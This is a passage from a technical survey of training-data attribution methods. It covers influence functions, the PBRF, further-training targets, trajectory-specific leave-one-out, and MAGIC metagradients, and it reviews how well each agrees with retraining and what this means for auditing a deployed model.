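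The PBRF avoids the noise of retraining, but it still depends on the seed through θₛ. Networks trained from different seeds have different PBRFs, and their average over many seeds may not equal the expected LOO effect.

### Predictions that fade as training continues

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, ask how long a prediction from the trained model stays accurate if training continues. They first show that influence functions don't require a convex loss. If the gradient is zero at the model's final parameters and the Hessian is invertible, slightly changing an example's weight in the loss creates a new zero-gradient point nearby, which the influence function approximates. But training on the changed loss may never reach that point.

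They then bound how far two runs can separate if they share their starting weights and batches but the loss in one is changed by a small amount ε. After any number of steps, the distance between their weights is at most

C · ε · S · (1 + e^(2AS))

where S is the sum of the step sizes so far. C limits how strongly the change affects the gradient, and A limits the steepness of the loss and how fast its gradient can vary. If A and C are both 1, the bound is about 8ε when S is 1 and about 1,200ε when S is 3. An influence function predicts a change proportional to ε, which is only reliable while the runs stay close together.

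A bound gives only the worst case, so Schioppa and colleagues also measured how far training with extra weight on 16 examples diverged from training without it. They continued training from saved checkpoints of two networks, the language model BERT fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. In both, the distance grew quickly at first and then exponentially at a slower rate. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth, but they disturbed each run only once, whereas the extra weight acts at every step.

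A second experiment tested the influence scores themselves:

1. Take a checkpoint and compute influence scores for 32 training examples on 16 queries, or 512 pairs.
2. For each training example, continue training with a hundredth of its loss subtracted from the batch loss at every step.
3. Continue training from the same checkpoint without this change, using the same batches and dropout.
4. After each step, correlate the 512 differences in query loss with the scores.

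Schioppa and colleagues repeated this with new examples 25 times for BERT and 9 times for the ResNet. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation using TracIn peaked at only about 0.3, then declined more slowly than BERT's. TracIn here multiplies the training example's gradient by the query's. The correlation also declined for T5, another language model, and for a vision transformer, where it was high at first. BERT's correlation lasted longer with plain stochastic gradient descent than with the Adam optimizer.

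The choice of solver can also make a working method look useless. The usual solver, conjugate gradient, requires positive curvature in every direction, but the ResNet's loss had a curvature of about −5 in one direction, far too negative for ordinary regularization to correct. With conjugate gradient, the correlation stayed around zero throughout. Schioppa and colleagues switched to the conjugate residual method, a related algorithm that allows negative curvature.

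They conclude that influence functions should not be evaluated by retraining from scratch, because the functions can predict only a limited number of further training steps. The evidence supports this for individual runs, but it does not show whether the average over many batch orders also becomes unpredictable, because each comparison used a single order. In the concrete-strength experiment, the averages were predictable even though single retrainings were not.

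*Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024) argues that the bound is too pessimistic and derives a less conservative one. It also argues that the size of the gradients determines how well influence functions work.

Schioppa and colleagues still consider influence functions useful for correcting a model's mistakes with a little fine-tuning. For a misclassified query, they find the 50 training examples that most support the wrong answer, change their labels to the right one, and take at most 50 training steps with extra weight on them. For BERT, this corrected many more mistakes than relabelling random examples with the same wrong label. For the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average and needed 6% fewer steps.

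Most of the relabelled examples had correct labels to begin with, so the method trains the model on some wrong labels. In a more realistic test on 14 misclassified online comments, Schioppa and colleagues paired each comment with an influential training comment that was mislabelled. Correcting these labels fixed the predictions in 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 when they shuffled the pairs. This shows that influence scores can be used to find examples that help fix a mistake, but not that those examples caused it.

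### Further training, averaged over data orders

One way to correct for extra training is to continue training twice from the finished model, once with the example and once without it, and take the difference. Bae and colleagues tried this on four small networks. Correlations with influence functions were 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for uncorrected continued training and 0.85 to 0.98 for the PBRF.

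Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, developed this comparison into a standard for people who have the training data and the finished model but cannot repeat the original training. This is often the position of someone who downloads a model that another organization trained. The target, called further training, is

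average over ξ of [g(θₛ, trained further on D∖z with ξ) − g(θₛ, trained further on D with ξ)]

where g is the output on the query and ξ stands for the random choices in further training, mainly the order of the data. Both runs start from θₛ and use the same ξ, and the average is over many values of ξ. Like the PBRF, this target depends on the particular model. But it uses the ordinary training loss, whereas Wei and colleagues point out that the PBRF's special objective is tailored to influence functions.

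They tested seven attribution methods on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a sentence-sentiment task with BERT. For each of 100 removed examples, they averaged over 100 data orders on the tabular data and 50 on the images and sentences, which takes 5,000 to 10,000 further-training runs per dataset.

In practice, subtracting the output of the run on the full data left a bias that changed from epoch to epoch on some datasets. For the main results, Wei and colleagues instead subtracted the average output over all the runs with an example removed. A positive score for the loss on a query therefore means that the loss was higher after removing that example than it was on average across the removals, though it may still have been lower than in the run on the full data.

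Multiplying the gradients of the training example and the query often gave the best match at first, but the match worsened as training continued. Influence functions that used curvature were more stable, and on some datasets improved with more training, but never matched as well as the gradient product at its peak. All the methods did considerably worse on CIFAR-10 and the BERT task than on tabular data.

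Averaging over more data orders improved the best match on every dataset, which suggests that a single further-training run is noisy too. Every run starts from the same trained weights, but the order of the remaining steps still affects the result.

Wei and colleagues leave open how long further training should last. After too few steps, the effect of one example may be too small to measure, while too many steps can change the model so much that the result no longer describes the original.

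### Unlearning an example and never having seen it

Local targets, which start from the trained model, describe a model that learned from an example before the example was removed from the training objective. The leave-one-out (LOO) effect concerns a model that never saw the example. These models have different training histories, and better measurement cannot remove that difference.

The loss with two valleys shows how this differs from retraining. Suppose an example seen early in training sends the run into the valley at θ = 1 instead of the one at −1. Removing the example's pull from the finished model moves θ only slightly away from 1, because the rest of the data now keeps it there.

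Starting from the trained model and retraining from scratch can also give different results for a memorised example, such as the lone penny-farthing. Once a network gives it the right label with a probability of 0.999, its loss has almost no gradient, so removing that gradient may barely change the network. But a network trained from scratch without the photograph might well mislabel it.

Many uses of attribution do not need the LOO effect. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a small MNIST training set. They used the PBRF to rank examples by how much removing each one would affect the model's loss on that same example. Checking the top 20% of the ranking found over 80% of the mislabelled digits, whereas checking 20% at random would find about 20%. Wei and colleagues add that someone with only the final model cannot measure what an example contributed during training,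 but can still measure how sensitive the model is to it.

The reply works well for finding errors in the data or deciding what to examine first. It is less convincing for paying data owners or settling a copyright dispute, where the question may be what the model would have been like without someone's work. A local score does not measure this, however accurately researchers compute it.

### Local targets in language models

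Research on language models has generally used the PBRF to define what an influence score means. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats it as the quantity its scores approximate. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses it to justify weighting the data for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) favours it because it leaves out changes caused by continued optimization.

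Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the scores find text that language models actually learned from. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For a grammatical rule, such as the one that makes "The boy hurt himself" correct and "The boy hurt herself" wrong, they did the following:

1. Find all the training sentences that contain the relevant construction.
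2. Train one model on the full text and another without those sentences.
3. Keep the test sentences that the full model gets right and the other gets wrong.
4. Check whether influence functions rank the removed sentences highly for these test sentences.

They also tested facts, such as the capital of Poland. On average, the highest-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or the fact. The results varied with the phenomenon, the size of the model and how the method approximated the Hessian.

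This experiment does not compare the scores with the PBRF or with further training. Retraining confirms that the removed sentences matter as a group, and the final step checks what the high-scoring sentences contain.

A sentence without the construction may still deserve a high score, because models can learn grammar from indirect evidence. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai and colleagues (2026) found such evidence for 15 grammatical phenomena. When they removed the most influential sentences among those without the relevant construction, accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

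## Fixing every random choice in one training run

Local targets avoid the noise of retraining, but they leave out everything that happened before training finished. Another proposal covers the whole run, from the random starting weights to the last step, and fixes every random choice in it. With s fixed, the final output f(D, s) is a deterministic function of the data, so each training example has an exact effect in that run, with no noise to average over.

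### One example followed through two steps

In *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) asked how a model's weights would differ at each step if one example had been missing. They compared the original run with one that has the same starting weights and batches, but in which the missing example's gradient is set to zero.

We return to the one-number model, with a step size of 0.5 and a starting value of θ = 4. The first batch contains only C = 9 and the second only A = 1. The gradient for C is 4 − 9 = −5, so this step raises θ by 2.5.

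| | Start | After the step on C | After the step on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| With C | 4 | 6.5 | 3.75 |
| Without C | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Difference | 0 | −2.5 | −1.25 |

The step on A halves the difference because the curvature is 1 and 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This is the earlier recursion for two runs that share their batches. If z appears at step k of T, removing it shifts the final weights by about

(I − ηH(T)) · … · (I − ηH(k+1)) · ηg/B

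where H(t) is the Hessian of the batch at step t. An example that appears in several epochs adds one such term for each appearance. The formula is exact here because the curvature is constant. In a network the curvature depends on the weights, so the formula is only a first-order approximation.

For the query with the value 2, the gradient at the end of the full run is 3.75 − 2 = 1.75. Multiplying this by the shift gives a predicted loss change of −2.19 when C is removed. The loss actually falls from 1.53 to 0.125, a change of −1.41. The slope is correct, but the prediction is off because the loss curves between the two outcomes. Removing one example from a large dataset usually moves the weights much less, which makes this error smaller.

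Hara and colleagues do the multiplication in reverse. They multiply the query's gradient, 1.75, by 0.5 to get 0.875, the sensitivity of the final loss to θ just before the step on A. Multiplying that by −2.5 gives −2.19 again. This method scores every training example for a given query in one backward pass, instead of needing a separate forward calculation for each.

To test the scores, Hara and colleagues trained models on 200 examples, then retrained them with each example left out in turn. They compared the scores with the retraining results using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For logistic regression, τ was 0.93 to 0.95 on three datasets. For a network with two layers of eight units, it was 0.75 on census data and 0.45 on both newsgroup posts and digits, where 0.45 means that about 72% of pairs were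 in the right order. The influence function's τ for the same network was 0.54 on census data, 0.37 on newsgroup posts and 0.27 on digits. Seed noise cannot explain the imperfect agreement, because the runs shared every random choice. The approximation behind the scores was already losing accuracy after 100 training steps.

Later work calls this target the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) defines it as the effect of removing an example from a single training step, so an example has a separate value for each time the model trains on it.

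### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* extends this calculation to modern optimizers and larger models. For plain gradient descent, its scores are the same derivative that Hara and colleagues computed. It treats the output as a function f(w) of a list of weights, one for each training example and all equal to 1 in the real run. Near that run,

f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + the sum of (wᵢ − 1) · ∂f/∂wᵢ over all examples i

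Removing z sets its weight w to 0, so the predicted change in f is −∂f/∂w. The prediction for a group is the sum of the predictions for its members.

The list of derivatives is a metagradient, meaning a gradient with respect to a choice made before training. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, introduced REPLAY, the algorithm that computes it:

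1. Train the model with all random choices fixed, and save its state (the weights and the optimizer's running averages) at a few points.
2. Compute the gradient of the output on the query with respect to the final state.
3. Go back one step, and calculate how the weight of each example in that batch affected the output through that step. Add the result to the example's score.
4. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the earlier state, and repeat until the start of training.

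Going backwards requires the state at every step, and saving every state takes too much storage for a large model. REPLAY saves only some states and recreates the others by rerunning short stretches of training from saved ones. It divides the run into k segments and recursively divides each segment when it reaches that segment. For a run of T steps, this takes roughly k·log_k(T) saved states and 1 + log_k(T) times the steps of one training run. With 1,024 steps, k = 2 means about 20 saved states and 11 times the steps, while k = 32 means about 64 saved states and three times the steps.

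*MAGIC* reports that each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One CIFAR-10 image took 15 minutes on one GPU, so the whole test set of 10,000 would take over 100 days.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces computation by running REPLAY on weighted mixtures of queries and estimating each query's scores from the results. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.45 with 100 backward passes for 500 queries, compared with 0.91 with one pass per query.

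### Changing the training to make the derivative useful

REPLAY gives an exact derivative, up to rounding, but Engstrom and colleagues found that for ordinary training procedures the derivative was often infinite and generally unhelpful. They wanted training to be "metasmooth", meaning that the derivative changes only gradually as the data changes.

The test uses three training runs. The first uses the original data, the second uses data shifted slightly in a random direction, and the third uses data shifted twice as far in the same direction. If a weight rises from the first run to the second, it should rise again from the second to the third. The measure averages this agreement over all the weights, with those that moved furthest counting most. It is 1 if every weight keeps moving the same way and −1 if every weight turns back.

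For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, wider layers, smaller final outputs and batch normalization before the activation function instead of after it all made training smoother, with a small loss of accuracy. Kwok and colleagues also found that a wider network was more stable. For language models, *MAGIC* adds a small constant inside a square root in the Adam optimizer, which keeps the derivative from growing too large.

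The scores therefore apply to a model trained with a modified procedure. Engstrom and colleagues tested how well such results carry over to standard training. They used metagradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images to damage the model. The altered images reduced accuracy from 92% to 78% under the smooth procedure and from 92.8% to 82.6% under the standard one. Much of the damage carried over, but an attack with 1,000 coordinated images is weak evidence about the effect of removing one image.

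Another, simpler workaround in *MAGIC* is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the attribution from there. The scores then leave out the effect of any data seen before that point. The ResNet-9 runs in *MAGIC* last only 600 steps, so the scores could leave out much of the training.

### Agreement with retraining, by removal size

*MAGIC* and *Sketched Metadifferentiation* tested the derivative by setting the weights of a random group of examples to zero and repeating the run with everything else fixed.

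| Model | Work | Share removed | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | *MAGIC* | 1% (500 images) | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2B, instruction fine-tuning | *MAGIC* | 1% (about 3,000 examples) | 0.97 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, ten seeds | *Sketched Metadifferentiation* | 1% (500 images) | 0.91 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, ten seeds | *Sketched Metadifferentiation* | 5% (2,500 images) | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-type model, fine-tuning on stories, four runs | *Sketched Metadifferentiation* | 1% (about 20 passages) | 0.995 |
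| GPT-2-type model, fine-tuning on stories, four runs | *Sketched Metadifferentiation* | 5% (about 100 passages) | 0.996 |

Existing methods reached only about 0.25 in the first test and did no better than chance in the second. *MAGIC* also reports lower agreement when 20% of the data is missing, because the straight-line approximation becomes less accurate further from the original run.

The smallest removal in these tests is 1% of the data, so none of them measures the effect of one example. If the remaining error comes only from smooth curvature, it shrinks faster than the effect as fewer examples are removed, so predictions for single removals should be nearly perfect. But if any change to the data, however small, also shifts the result by a random amount of fixed typical size, those predictions could be poor. The combined effect of 500 images varies about √500, or 22, times as much as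 a typical single effect. A shift large enough to lower the correlation for 500-image removals from 1 to 0.96 would be 6.5 times the size of a typical single effect, and would lower the correlation for single removals to about 0.15.

Curvature probably explains most of the error on CIFAR-10, because a fixed jolt would matter less for larger removals, yet the LDS fell when more images were missing. A jolt could still matter when only one image is removed. The fine-tuning result is much stronger evidence. The LDS was 0.995 with only 20 passages missing, so the same calculation gives a correlation of at least 0.91 on single removals, provided that smaller removals do not cause larger jolts.

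### Tests on single removals

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, did measure single removals. (Junwei Deng, the first author, also led the work on *dattri*.) They took an example out of one training step, finished the run with everything else unchanged, and compared the result with scores from the first-order recursion. They divide the errors into three kinds:

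- **Configuration:** the formula assumes a different training procedure from the one that produced the model, such as plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.
- **Algorithm:** the formula uses a straight-line approximation at each step.
- **System:** rounding and nondeterministic GPU operations change the result.

The formula worked much better when it matched the optimizer used in training. For GPT-2 with a step size of 0.0001, the rank correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.73 when the formula followed AdamW. For a small network trained with plain gradient descent, the AdamW formula did worse.

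The remaining error depended mostly on the step size and on how many steps followed the removal. These are the rank correlations for two networks trained with AdamW on MNIST digits:

| Step size | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.000001 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The best results came from networks that hardly trained. Each run lasted 78 steps, so with a step size of 0.000001, AdamW would move each weight by at most about 0.00008 in total. At 0.001, a common setting for AdamW, the scores were poor even without seed noise.

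Longer runs also reduced the agreement. With a step size of 0.0001, doubling the GPT-2 training passages from 512 to 1,024 doubled the steps from 48 to 96 and lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33.

These results do not show that *MAGIC* would fail on single examples. Deng and colleagues approximated the Hessian and, in most of their experiments, used only some of the network's weights, while *MAGIC* does neither. They leave the analysis of its errors to future work.

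### When an exact derivative gives the wrong answer

An exact derivative predicts the effect of a very small change in an example's weight. Removal changes the weight from 1 to 0, and in an unstable run that can lead to a completely different outcome.

The loss with two valleys shows this. Suppose one step on z moves θ from −0.001 to 0.001, and training then continues on the other data with η = 0.1. The run ends at 1 with z and at −1 without it.

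| Steps after z | Change predicted by the derivative | Actual change from removing z |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | −0.81 | −1.19 |
| 90 | −0.05 | −1.98 |
| 150 | less than a millionth | −2.00 |

Every prediction uses the correct derivative. Slightly reducing the weight of z leaves the run on the same side of the ridge, and the valley then pulls it back to 1. Further training shrinks the derivative while the true effect of removal grows to its maximum.

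Averaging the derivative over seeds does not necessarily fix this. Suppose the seed places θ uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, and z shifts it by 0.002. Removing z then sends 1% of runs to the other valley, so the expected effect is −0.02. But after enough training, the derivative is close to zero in almost every run, so averaging it over a modest number of runs would miss the effect. This failure is not inevitable, since averages of derivatives predicted the expected effects well in the concrete-strength experiment.

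In long runs, the derivative can also become too large to use. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied *MAGIC* to language models trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. In a model with 86 million weights, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each backward step. Over 30,518 steps, this growth multiplies the gradient by at least 10⁵², while a 32-bit floating-point number can hold at most about 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

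Lee and colleagues then limited the size of the gradient during the backward pass, which made all the scores finite but no longer exact. The LDS was 0.22 under one seed and 0.17 under the other. Twelve retrained models per seed were too few to distinguish these values from zero or from a moderately good score.

Shorter stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million weights, trained for another 100 steps, and attributed only those steps. The median LDS was at least 0.99 at three of the four checkpoints and at least 0.86 at the other. But in the smaller model, the median LDS fell to −0.08 when they extended the stretch to 400 steps. They also used smaller batches in the longer runs, so the number of steps may not be the only cause of the drop.

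### Whether the answer holds for the next run

Lee and colleagues also compared the scores of the same blocks of text across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and found rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. A ranking that predicted the effects of removing blocks almost perfectly in one run was therefore nearly useless for another.

Estimating the expected effect requires averaging over many runs. By the earlier formula for averages, two averages that should correlate at 0.9 need about 91 runs each if scores from two seeds correlate at 0.09, and about 890 runs each if the scores correlate at 0.01.

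Patterns among whole types of text were much more repeatable. Worked arithmetic examples in the same format as the test questions made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their expected share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of random text.

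The effect of removing an example z still includes training noise when the seed s is fixed. The single-run effect is the expected effect plus the difference between the noise terms for the runs with and without z. Fixing s makes this difference a definite number, but it remains part of the single-run effect. In an unstable run, it may be most of that effect.

### Questions about the model that was deployed

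*MAGIC* defends the single-run target by arguing that people often want to know about one specific model. This is a good argument when only one model was put to use. If a bank's model rejects an applicant, the applicant, an auditor or a court may want to know whether that model would have accepted her if it had been trained without a certain mislabelled record. An average over models the bank never trained does not answer this question, because the record may have changed the deployed model's decision but make no difference in most other models.

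The answer can still be misleading if almost any change to the data would have reversed the decision, as may be true of the self-employed woman in Black and Fredrikson's census data. An auditor can check this by removing other records at random. If 40 out of 100 random removals also reverse the decision, there is little reason to single out the mislabelled record for blame, even though the decision did depend on it.

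The question also has to specify how to remove the record, because different removal methods lead to different runs even with the same seed. If training is unstable, one method may produce a model that accepts the applicant and another a model that rejects them.

Answering the question for a real model also requires an exactly repeatable run. REPLAY depends on this too, because it recreates the states it did not save. When Lee and colleagues' main run hit a time limit at step 88,788 of 91,553, they resumed it from the saved weights, optimizer state, position in the data and state of the random-number generator. Exact repetition also requires deterministic GPU operations and the same type of GPU.

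Deng and colleagues found that system errors were small compared with the other errors, but they measured this on runs of 78 steps. In Summers and Dinneen's full-length CIFAR-10 runs, GPU rounding alone changed about as many predictions as a new seed did.

Before removing a record, an auditor should repeat the original run unchanged and check that the weights exactly match the deployed model's. If they don't, a run without the record would differ from the deployed model for other reasons too, and the comparison could not isolate the record's effect. Even if the weights match, *MAGIC* may not give useful scores if the developer did not use a smooth training procedure. Retraining without the record would still measure its effect in that run, but would require a full training run for each record.

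A developer choosing data for the next model, by contrast, needs the expected effect of removing an example, because the next run will have new random choices.
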